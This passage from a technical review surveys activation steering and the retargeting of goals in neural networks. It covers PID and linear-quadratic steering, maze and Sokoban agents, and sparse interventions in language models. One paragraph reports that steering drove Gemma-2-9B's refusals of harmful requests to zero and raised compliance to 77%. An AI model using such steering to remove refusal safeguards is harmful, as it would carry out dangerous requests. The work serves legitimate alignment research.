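Strong pushes behave differently in a real transformer because of normalisation. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. In the earlier example of a state of length 100, a push of 5 at right angles turned the state by about 3 degrees. A push of 100 would turn it by 45 degrees, and a push of 1,000 by 84. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, when every token position receives the push, the output scores approach fixed values as the strength grows, and that these values depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt.

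At extreme steering strength, the experimenter completely determines the next-token probabilities, but the model can't answer a question because the question no longer affects its output. Cross-entropy also levels off, so the quadratic law holds only for weak steering.

In tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the peaks, the quadratic drop in performance near zero strength and the levelling-off. The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. M predicted which tokens would dominate when steering was applied at the last layer, but not at a middle layer. Most steering takes place at middle layers, where the theory describes the general shape of the response but not the particular words.

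### Attention rerouting

Neither theory identifies what goes wrong inside the network. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured one cause, in a kind of steering that alters attention directly. In an attention head, each token has a query vector, and the head compares it with a key vector for every available token. The better the match, the more that token contributes. Query-space steering adds a vector r to the query, at strength λ, which changes the score of a token with key k by

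λ(r·k)/√d,

where d is the length of the query vector. An equal change for all tokens would have no effect, since only differences between scores matter. Unequal changes move attention from some tokens to others, and this is attention rerouting.

In contexts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and the shift grew with steering strength. This can make a model fail to use information in its prompt. For example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a school maths problem was missing the price of a pizza, although the prompt included it.

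Preventing all rerouting is no solution. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the steering vector that interacted most with the keys, the side effects shrank but so did most of the steering. They then removed only the parts that shift attention from the important tokens to the rest, and only in the fifth of the heads most prone to such shifts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave:

| | Unsteered | Query steering | With the harmful parts removed |
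|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, as rated by a model (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Truthfulness score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School maths, % correct | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions, % correct | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |

The correction restored most of the lost accuracy while barely weakening the steering, which is good evidence that rerouting caused much of the damage. It is also evidence against treating side effects purely as random noise, because the harm was concentrated in a few directions that the experimenters could remove. The uncorrected losses are partly due to the steering strength, since Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most steering, regardless of how much accuracy was lost.

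This result may not extend to the more common practice of adding a vector to the residual stream. Such a vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP activations together, and nobody has isolated how much of the effect comes from rerouting.

### Proportional and integral correction

If the right strength varies from prompt to prompt, it makes sense to measure how far the model is from the target and adjust the push. The simplest rule is proportional correction. At every step the controller removes a fraction k of the error, while a constant disturbance adds d:

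new error = old error − k × old error + d.

With k = 0.5 and d = 1, an error that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. At 2 the correction is 1, just enough to cancel the disturbance. In general the error settles at d/k rather than 0, because without an error there would be no correction to oppose the disturbance. Raising k to 1 reduces the remaining error to 1, but when k is above 1 the error oscillates, and when k is above 2 the oscillations grow without limit.

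An integral term removes the remaining error by also subtracting a multiple of the running sum of past errors. The sum grows as long as the error is positive, so the system can come to rest only when the error is zero. By then the sum is large enough to cancel the disturbance by itself. If the multiple is 0.1 in our example, the error climbs to 1.65, reaches zero after about a dozen steps, dips slightly below it and then settles. A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, reduces this dip, called overshoot. Engineers call a controller with all three terms a PID controller.

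### PID steering acts across layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that ordinary steering with difference-of-means vectors corresponds to proportional control. Their error at layer j, r(j), is the average activation on target examples minus the average on the examples they want to change. The PID version adds the vector

u(j) = K_p r(j) + K_i [r(0) + ... + r(j−1)] + K_d [r(j) − r(j−1)]

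at layer j. At layer 3, for instance, the integral term contains the errors from layers 0, 1 and 2.

The controller therefore acts across layers rather than across tokens. If an answer drifts after 200 tokens, the integral term does not accumulate that drift. Nguyen and colleagues also compute the errors from averages over training examples, then apply the resulting vectors to new prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe this as effectively open-loop, meaning that the steering does not adjust to the activations on the current prompt.

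The theory is also limited because a push at one layer reaches the next only through that layer's computation, which may be unable to produce some directions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under conditions that keep the loop stable, the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that lies in directions the layer can produce. This is the same obstacle as in Kalman's test. A language model also has only a few dozen layers, so a controller that needs many steps to settle may run out of layers.

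In their experiments, PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. The closest proportional method, Mean-AcT, reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so the advantage over Mean-AcT is modest. When Skifstad and colleagues ran both methods, PID steering did worse than Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B and about the same on Llama-3-8B, and neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. Skifstad and colleagues developed a competing method, but their results suggest that the benefit of the integral term depends heavily on the set-up.

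### Linear-quadratic steering

Skifstad and colleagues' method measures the current activations and accounts for how later layers will change each push. For every layer, they compute a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input affects its output. These matrices let them approximate the network as a linear system in which each layer is one step. A standard way to control such a system is the linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes.

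In a one-step example, suppose the error is 2 and the controller minimizes the square of the remaining error plus the square of its push. The best push is 1, which leaves an error of 1. If a later layer doubles whatever the controller adds, the best push is only 0.8, which removes 1.6 of the error and leaves 0.4. A controller that accounts for the doubling can therefore push less and end closer to the target than it would without the doubling. It still stops short of the target, because removing the remaining error would increase the squared push by more than it reduced the squared error.

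For a real model, the calculation runs backwards from the last layer and gives a matrix K for each layer. During generation, the controller adds

(b − v·h) K v

to the activation h of the last token, where v is the feature direction, v·h is the feature's present strength and b is the target strength. If the feature is already at its target, the push is zero. K stays fixed for all prompts, since recomputing the Jacobians each time would be too slow. The push reaches only one token position per pass, but it enters at all layers and recurs for every new token, so the intervention is neither sparse in layers nor brief.

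Skifstad and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, and with a PID controller of their own that measures errors during the run. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-14B:

| Method | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity under toxicity steering | Truthfulness score | Knowledge test under truthfulness steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.26 | 8.30 | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| Activation addition | 0.16 | 10.81 | 55.9 | 61.0 |
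| Mean-AcT | 3.64 | 10.03 | 55.8 | 80.3 |
| PID with online errors | 0.60 | 8.17 | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| ODESteer | 0.68 | 10.82 | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.12 | 9.01 | 76.3 | 71.7 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and a large rise suggests less fluent writing. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. Linear-quadratic steering had the lowest toxicity and the highest truthfulness score, as it also did on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. But its truthfulness steering lowered the knowledge score by about 7 points on the Qwen model. ODESteer, a more elaborate method than the others in the table, came within 5 points on truthfulness with almost no drop in the knowledge score. On Gemma-2-2B, linear-quadratic toxicity steering raised perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26, more than any other method did. The main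 comparisons cover behaviour and text quality but not intervention energy, so they don't establish that the method achieves a given effect with the smallest intervention.

Moving a feature does not always produce the intended behaviour. In another experiment, Skifstad and colleagues tried to make chat models comply with harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate fell from 100% to zero, but only 14% of the responses carried out the request. The others avoided it without refusing. Applying the controller at every token position raised compliance to 77%.

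Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026) develop a more general theory of minimal pushes in *Mean-field Token Steering*. They treat the tokens as a very large population of points on a sphere that move as they pass through the layers, and derive the correction that carries the population from one given distribution to another with the least total squared effort. Their numerical examples use a circle and an ordinary sphere, not a trained language model. To apply the theory, an experimenter would have to know which final distribution of activations corresponds to, say, an honest answer.

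### Testing the linear approximation

All of these theories assume, in some form, that the network responds almost linearly to small changes. For normalisation alone, this can be checked with the earlier example of a state of length 100 and a push at right angles to it. The linear approximation is very accurate for weak pushes but poor once the push is comparable in length to the state. For a push of 5, it puts the share of the push in the rescaled vector at 5%, and the exact figure is 4.99%. For a push of 50 the figures are 50% and 45%, and for a push of 100 they are 100% and 71%.

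Linear-quadratic steering also assumes that Jacobians vary little between prompts, because it uses the same ones for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues tested this assumption on Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer. Their similarity score is 1 when the strongest directions of two Jacobians match completely. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones. Even for prompts about the same subject, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. The assumption is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where experimenters most often steer. The score also compares only the strongest directions, and a steering vector may not lie along them.

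They also prove a bound on how far the controlled activations can stray from their intended course. For each layer, the bound includes an error of up to (L/2)δ², where δ is the distance from the point of linearisation and L measures how curved the layer's response is. With L at 0.02, a distance of 5 gives an error of 0.25, or 5% of the distance, while a distance of 50 gives an error of 25, or half the distance. In ten test runs the real error stayed within the bound, but this was an easy test because they had set L to the largest value observed in similar runs.

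These checks concern a single pass through the network, which produces one token, but the choice of that token is not linear. Suppose the model always picks the top-scoring token, and the two best candidates score 5.00 and 4.99. A push that shifts the difference by 0.02 in favour of the second changes the choice, but the same push would not change it if the scores were 5 and 3. Once the choice changes, every later pass has a different input, and a linear approximation around the original run may no longer describe the new one.

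## Experiments on small networks that pursue a goal

In the linear systems described earlier, a push mostly faded as it spread, so distant targets needed strong or repeated inputs. A network that plans might be much easier to redirect. If it chooses each action by working out how to reach a goal, an experimenter only has to change the goal, and the network produces the later actions, just as a navigation app changes the route when given a new address.

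### The argument for retargeting

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, turned this idea into a proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), subtitled "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two premises:

- The network contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and finds actions that achieve it, whatever the goal is.
- The network has an internal representation of the target that people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. This would follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which systems that learn about the same world tend to form many of the same concepts.

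If both premises are true, someone with good enough tools for reading the network can locate the search process and the representation of a chosen target, and make that target the goal of the search. The network would then use all of its planning ability to pursue that target.

Wentworth describes this last step as either rewiring the search, which changes its structure, or setting its input, which changes activations. He expects that developers would have to retarget the search regularly during training, while it is still forming, so even in his version a single small edit is probably not enough. He also leaves open which target to choose, and he doesn't consider the proposal robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

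Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the search premise is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also argued that search takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its computation would go into proposing those plans. Suppose a delivery planner proposes ten routes, all of which end at the depot. If someone changes only the final choice, so that it picks the route ending nearest the airport, the planner will still choose a route to the depot.

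Wentworth replied that the shortcuts a search relies on can be general too. A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends whichever partial route has the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. In a maze, one can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, which works for any destination. He listed one colleague's tasks, which ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad, as evidence that people have a retargetable search. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain.

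Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible moves but also depends on specialised estimates of which moves lead to a win and on tables of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but these estimates and tables would be nearly useless. A retargeted system may therefore pursue its new goal much less competently than its old one.

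Shah's and Wentworth's views did move closer together. Shah had pictured a system that consists of one large search for one goal, which training would fill with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had in mind a search routine that the system calls repeatedly on subproblems, and he would retarget only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built like this and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how trained networks work, which researchers can investigate in small ones.

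### One activation in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and computes the probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, so the mouse's destination depends on the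 maze's layout even without any intervention.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found eleven whose positive values mark where the cheese is in the maze. When they set a single activation in one of these, channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

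This intervention is about as small as possible in the number of places it changes, but the experimenters reapplied it at every step because the network has no memory and computes each move from the current picture. If they had stopped, the only lasting effect would have been the mouse's new position.

It is harder to judge whether the edit is weak. According to the group's earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, channel 55 normally has positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere, so the edit gives an empty square the sign that marks cheese. Mini and colleagues call +5.5 a large value, and they tuned it by hand on one maze. But a value that is extreme for one activation can still be small relative to the whole layer. If a typical activation had a size of 0.5, the layer's activation vector would have a length of about 90, and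 a change of 5.5 would be 6% of that.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and computed the probability of every move along the shortest path to that square. A path's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a path of two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

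These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without deviating 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. The mouse may reach the square considerably more often than this, because it can also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn.

For the eleven-channel edit, Mini and colleagues set one activation in each channel to +1.0. If all the activations start near zero, the intervention energy at each step is about 11, compared with about 30 for the single edit of +5.5. The eleven-channel edit therefore had a slightly stronger effect with roughly a third of the energy.

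### Redundant representations in the maze network

Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. Its representation of the goal is redundant, meaning that several parts of the network carry the same information, and editing some of them leaves the others unchanged. The unedited parts weakened the effect of the edits, but the edits often still worked.

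The edit also worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. A general-purpose search would work with any square as its destination. This network works best near the places where it found cheese in training, even when the cheese is real. The result fits Shah's picture of a system tuned to its training better than it fits Wentworth's.

In a separate test, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze lay in a different place, and in 11% when it lay in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese. The 40% figure counts any change of move, not only moves towards the new position. In some mazes the move should not change, because both positions can lie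 in the same direction from the fork.

A control with random channels gives weaker support. Across all the open squares in 30 mazes, replacing the eleven cheese-tracking channels changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions differed and 0.88% when they matched. Replacing eleven random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had the predicted larger effect when the positions differed, and the difference was small. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels only tracked the cheese. Averaging over all squares may also hide large changes at a few important ones.

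### A changed goal or a false location

The +5.5 edit may change where the network detects cheese rather than what it pursues. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, both recorded at the mouse's starting square. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and often moved exactly as if they had hidden it. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. The group's earlier post suggests this is because the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal makes no difference. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so subtracting the vector did more than just disturb the network.

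On this reading, the single-activation edit makes the network represent cheese where there is none, but leaves its tendency to approach cheese unchanged. The difference between misplacing the goal and changing it is unimportant for controlling the route but essential to Wentworth's proposal, because a system with false information about where its goal is still has the old goal.

Mini and colleagues also built a vector for the top-right corner, using a maze they had altered so that the mouse could get further into the corner. Adding the vector increased the mouse's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it did not reduce the attraction. Neither this vector nor the cheese vector worked in both directions, so neither acted as a simple dial for its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector still produced both effects at once.

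Some of the mouse's behaviour may not involve a goal representation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* identifies another channel, number 121, as the source of a tendency to go up. In the author's interpretation, the last layers respond to a high total in this channel as if the cheese were above the mouse. In mazes like those used in training, a high total almost always does mean that the cheese is above the mouse. In other mazes the cheese was usually somewhere else, but the mouse still went up in 96% of the cases with a high total. Such a shortcut has no destination for an experimenter to change.

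Unlike the cheese in the maze experiments, some goals don't have their own channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to an agent that has to collect several items. It finds that the agent selects its targets mainly through regions of strongly negative activation, which become much more positive as the agent collects the items.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gives further evidence that representations of a goal can guide movement. It studies a different kind of agent, which learns to reach a given goal without any reward programmed for approaching it. The agent moved towards the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. The experimenters then made the representation of one patch of the environment match the goal's.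 This patch strongly attracted the agent, which often detoured through it even on runs that ended at the true goal. Recording only whether the agent reached the goal would have missed this effect.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

The maze results show that a network can have an editable representation of a destination, but they are poor evidence of search. The puzzle game Sokoban is a better test. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

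*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. It has memory because its three layers pass information forward from step to step, and the network runs through them three times before each move. In each layer, every square of the board has its own vector of 32 activations.

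To decode a plan, Bush and colleagues trained probes on these vectors. For a given square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The probe computes a score for each answer k,

score(k) = w(k)·g,

where g is the square's activation vector and w(k) is a vector of 32 learned numbers, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Repeating this for all 64 squares gives a map of arrows. The arrows usually join into connected paths that lead from boxes to targets, although individual arrows are often wrong.

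The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board position. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations improved them little, which suggests that the network stores the information about each square at that square.

The maps also change as expected from a search, with paths growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the agent's map changed to a new route. When they removed a wall that blocked a shorter route, the map changed only in some levels. The maps become more accurate if the agent has to wait before its first move, which gives it more time to compute.

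Bush and colleagues made levels in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent didn't need to wait when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting when it was 14 squares long. It's hard to see why longer corridors would require more time if the agent only applied a fixed rule to the board.

### Changing the plan

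Bush and colleagues also used the probe vectors to steer the agent. For example, they added w(never) to a square's activations to make the agent represent that square as "never". They tested steering on 200 levels that each had a short and a long path to the boxes, and on another 200 that each had a short and a long route for pushing one box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to every square of the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

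As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The success rates, with standard deviations for the random vectors, were:

| | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box's route, trained vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
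| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better than the random ones in every test, but the controls for the agent's path raise doubts about how much the vectors' direction matters. Random vectors succeeded there in an average of 27.8% of levels over five probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance of the squares on the short path can make the agent avoid them. The clearest evidence that direction matters is the box's route at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%.

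These interventions are neither very sparse nor brief. If the short route has five squares, the edit changes 32 activations at each of six squares, or 9% of the layer. The experimenters applied the "never" vectors at every step of the level, but stopped applying the direction part once the agent had stepped onto the chosen square or pushed the box off it. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

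Success also fell when the vectors were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares along the long route raised success at low strength but lowered it at high strength. This matches the trade-off in the theories of steering strength, though here success is measured over a whole sequence of moves.

A further experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to a small, temporary intervention with a lasting effect. They took 200 blocked-corridor levels that the agent could not solve without waiting. They added one direction vector at the corridor entrance, one at the box beside it, or both, and stopped as soon as the agent moved the box. In many cases the agent then solved the rest of the level by itself. At layer 2, the edit at the entrance was highly successful, while the edit at the box did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the edit at the box worked much better than the edit at the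 entrance.

The edit could be brief because the agent planned well enough on its own once a single decision was corrected. The edit also pushed the agent towards what it was already trained to do. In all of these experiments, the interventions changed the agent's route but not its goal of putting the boxes on the targets, so they do not test Wentworth's proposal directly. A direct test would make the agent deliver boxes to squares that are not targets and check whether it plans those deliveries as well as ordinary ones.

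### Later work on Sokoban agents

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) independently found plans in an agent of the same family, using similar probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that this agent's plans can be read without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 carry plans. In a channel for "right", for instance, a high activation at a square means a box or the agent will move right from there. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the first is over. To change the second move, an experimenter therefore has to edit the long-term channel at that square.

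To test whether the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory at each step but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the 59 plan channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The remaining 22 plan channels preserved some of the agent's ability, so the plan is partly redundant here too.

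They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different next action. Over 10,000 moves, the success rates were:

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7 |

The edit with the best score is the least useful for redirecting a long sequence of moves. It acts just before the output, after the planning is over, so an experimenter would have to specify every move of a new route. Editing the box-movement channels is slightly less reliable for changing a single move, but it changes the plan that later moves follow. Editing the agent-movement channels scores lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was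 pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that build the plans and found that certain groups extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Negative activations at obstacles travel back along a path and erase it, which lets an alternative form. This is a real search, but the weights encode the moves of one game and favour straight lines over turns. The same weights perform the search and encode its shortcuts, so this agent doesn't have the separate general-purpose routine that Wentworth described. But the paths grow from wherever the targets are, so, as he predicted, the shortcuts are not specific to one destination.

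In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's weights instead of its activations. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4 let it maintain longer paths and solve a 40×40 level. An experimenter could in principle have written a path into the activations by hand, but would have needed to know the solution, whereas changing the weights made the agent better at finding one itself. This is a single demonstration, although the researchers found similar plan channels and path-extending weights in four other agents that they trained separately.

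### From board squares to general goals

The maze and Sokoban networks are convolutional, so they apply the same computation at every position of a grid. Their internal layers keep the layout of the board, so an experimenter who wants to change the plan at one square knows roughly where to look. But a goal such as "do what the user intends" has no position on a grid, and the architecture of a large language model doesn't indicate where such a goal would be stored, or whether it would be in one place or many.

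The goals are also unusually simple. In both games, success depends on where things are, and a researcher can see at once whether an edit has worked. Mini and colleagues chose their network partly because its behaviour is easy to visualise. That was sensible for a first experiment, but it makes their success weak evidence about networks that are harder to inspect. Partial success at redirecting a maze network leaves open whether larger models can be retargeted, though failure would have made that look hopeless.

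Bush and colleagues extended their method to a Sokoban agent without memory and to a simplified version of Pac-Man, and reported evidence of planning in both. They consider it an open question whether a general agent in a general environment learns to plan. Even if it does, redundancy may make it harder to control than the agents in these games. The maze network had eleven known cheese channels and some unknown circuits, but no part of it is known to compare them and correct discrepancies. A model that did this might undo even a precise edit to a few of its representations.

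## Experiments on single answers from language models

Language models, unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, come with no map of where to intervene, so experimenters have to search for suitable places. Most of these experiments measure a single word or one short answer. Such answers are easy to score, and they are also the easiest to steer because the model has little time to drift or recover.

### Choosing a few sites

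Zhang's method for this search is sparse internal control, in a paper that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2026. It starts from the three conditions for control given earlier, which limit the remaining distance to the target, the change on unrelated prompts and the intervention energy. Among all interventions that satisfy them, Zhang looks for the one with the smallest value of

number of site-direction pairs + λ × energy,

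where λ is the price of energy relative to the price of one more pair.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are nearly four trillion ways to choose eight of them, even with only one token position and one direction for each head. That is too many to test, so Zhang first uses derivatives to estimate how much a slight push at each candidate site would change the model's score on each prompt. If these effects added up, choosing sites would mean finding a few columns of numbers that sum to the requested changes. Zhang picks a small set of sites on this assumption, adjusts the strengths of all the pushes together, and then runs the real model to check whether the result satisfies the three conditions.

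There are two rules for picking the set. Driver-OMP repeatedly adds the site whose effects best match the pattern of changes still missing. Coverage-Driver counts how far a site moves each prompt's score in the right direction, but only up to the requested amount, so it favours sites that help prompts the other sites have moved too little. Suppose the goal is to raise the scores of three prompts by 1 each. At unit strength, site A raises them by 3, 1 and 1, and site B raises each by 0.8. Coverage-Driver picks A because it raises every score by at least 1. Driver-OMP picks B because multiplying B's strength by 1.25 gives exactly the requested changes, which A can't do at any strength.

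### Results with up to eight sites

In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of the correct name, here "Mary", minus the logit of the other name. Each prompt has a partner with a different score, and the aim is to make the first prompt produce its partner's score. In the multiple-choice task, Qwen3-4B answers exam questions in the humanities and in science and technology. The partner is the same question with the correct option and a wrong one swapped.

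The table gives the share of the original distance to the target that remained after the push, so 0 is a perfect result and 1 is no progress:

| How the sites were chosen | Word reference | Humanities | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Highest individual scores | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
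| Step-by-step search in the real model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Pushing a model at a few well-chosen sites can therefore move it most of the way to a specified score. Pushing at random sites made the multiple-choice results worse than not pushing. The slower search, which tests candidates in the real model, did best on every task, so using the linear estimate loses some accuracy.

These results depend heavily on where the directions come from. For each prompt, Zhang subtracts the prompt's activations from those of its partner, then adds the difference multiplied by a chosen strength. At a strength of 1, this replaces the activation at the site with the partner's. The experimenter must therefore already have a prompt that produces the desired output. The results in the table also come from the same prompts that were used to choose the sites.

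Zhang also tests ordinary steering vectors, averaging the differences over a training set and using the result on new prompts. Of the six tests in the paper, five are easy to set side by side. These are the results of Coverage-Driver on new science and technology questions, except that the reversal row pools three selection rules:

| Test | What counts as a pass | Direction from each pair | Averaged direction |
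|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | At most 0.4 of the distance remains | 8 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 |
| Reversal | The opposite push takes the partner prompt back | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Dose response | The score rises steadily with the dose | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Feedback | Adjusting the dose brings the average score to a requested value | 47 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Off-target preservation | Answers to unrelated prompts barely change | 0 of 8 | Not measured |

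Three of the 48 requested values were within tolerance before any push, and feedback with averaged directions did hardly better. A controller that can change only the size of the push helps little if the direction is wrong.

The off-target failures were large. Zhang sets a limit of 0.001 on the KL divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities has moved. If a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, a shift to 88.6% and 11.4% reaches this limit. On science and technology questions, the average divergence was between 0.119 and 0.582, depending on the selection rule. In the two-word example, the lower figure corresponds to a shift from 90% to about 70%. So even the runs that reached their targets did not meet Zhang's definition of control at this limit.

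In the sixth test, which examined reuse, the network sites that Driver-OMP had chosen still mattered for new questions, but the same push did not work. When Zhang kept those sites but refitted their strengths, using the new questions' own directions and targets, the push recovered about 99% of the requested change. When everything stayed frozen, it recovered about 2%.

In sentiment steering on GPT-2 small, Coverage-Driver again reached the target in all eight runs with pair-specific directions and in none with averaged ones. In refusal steering on Qwen3-1.7B, no run came close enough to the target at the normal dose and none passed the reversal test, even though the score rose steadily with the dose in all 48 curves. The dose curves alone would have made refusal look like the most controllable behaviour.

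In these experiments, "small" means only that the changes are made in few places. Zhang fitted their strengths in the multiple-choice and refusal experiments without a separate energy limit or a penalty for off-target change. Adding both is the obvious next experiment, and Zhang proposes it.

### Single neurons and single numbers

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened in even fewer places. An attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat outputs 128 numbers, and they changed these one at a time while the model answered yes-or-no questions. In one head, changing number 84 alone raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%. SADI, an earlier method that steers the whole head, reached 73.7%. Changing certain other numbers in the same head lowered accuracy, so steering the whole head mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

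This happens because the next weight matrix turns the head's output x into x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ..., where each W is a fixed column of weights. Raising one x therefore adds more of its column, which favours some output tokens over others. In Feng and colleagues' example, the right answer is "yes" and number 84 favours "yes". If it does so for every question, the gain may come from correcting a bias towards "no" rather than from better reading. Number 84 was also the best of 32 that they tried in this head, so the measured gain probably overstates its real effect.

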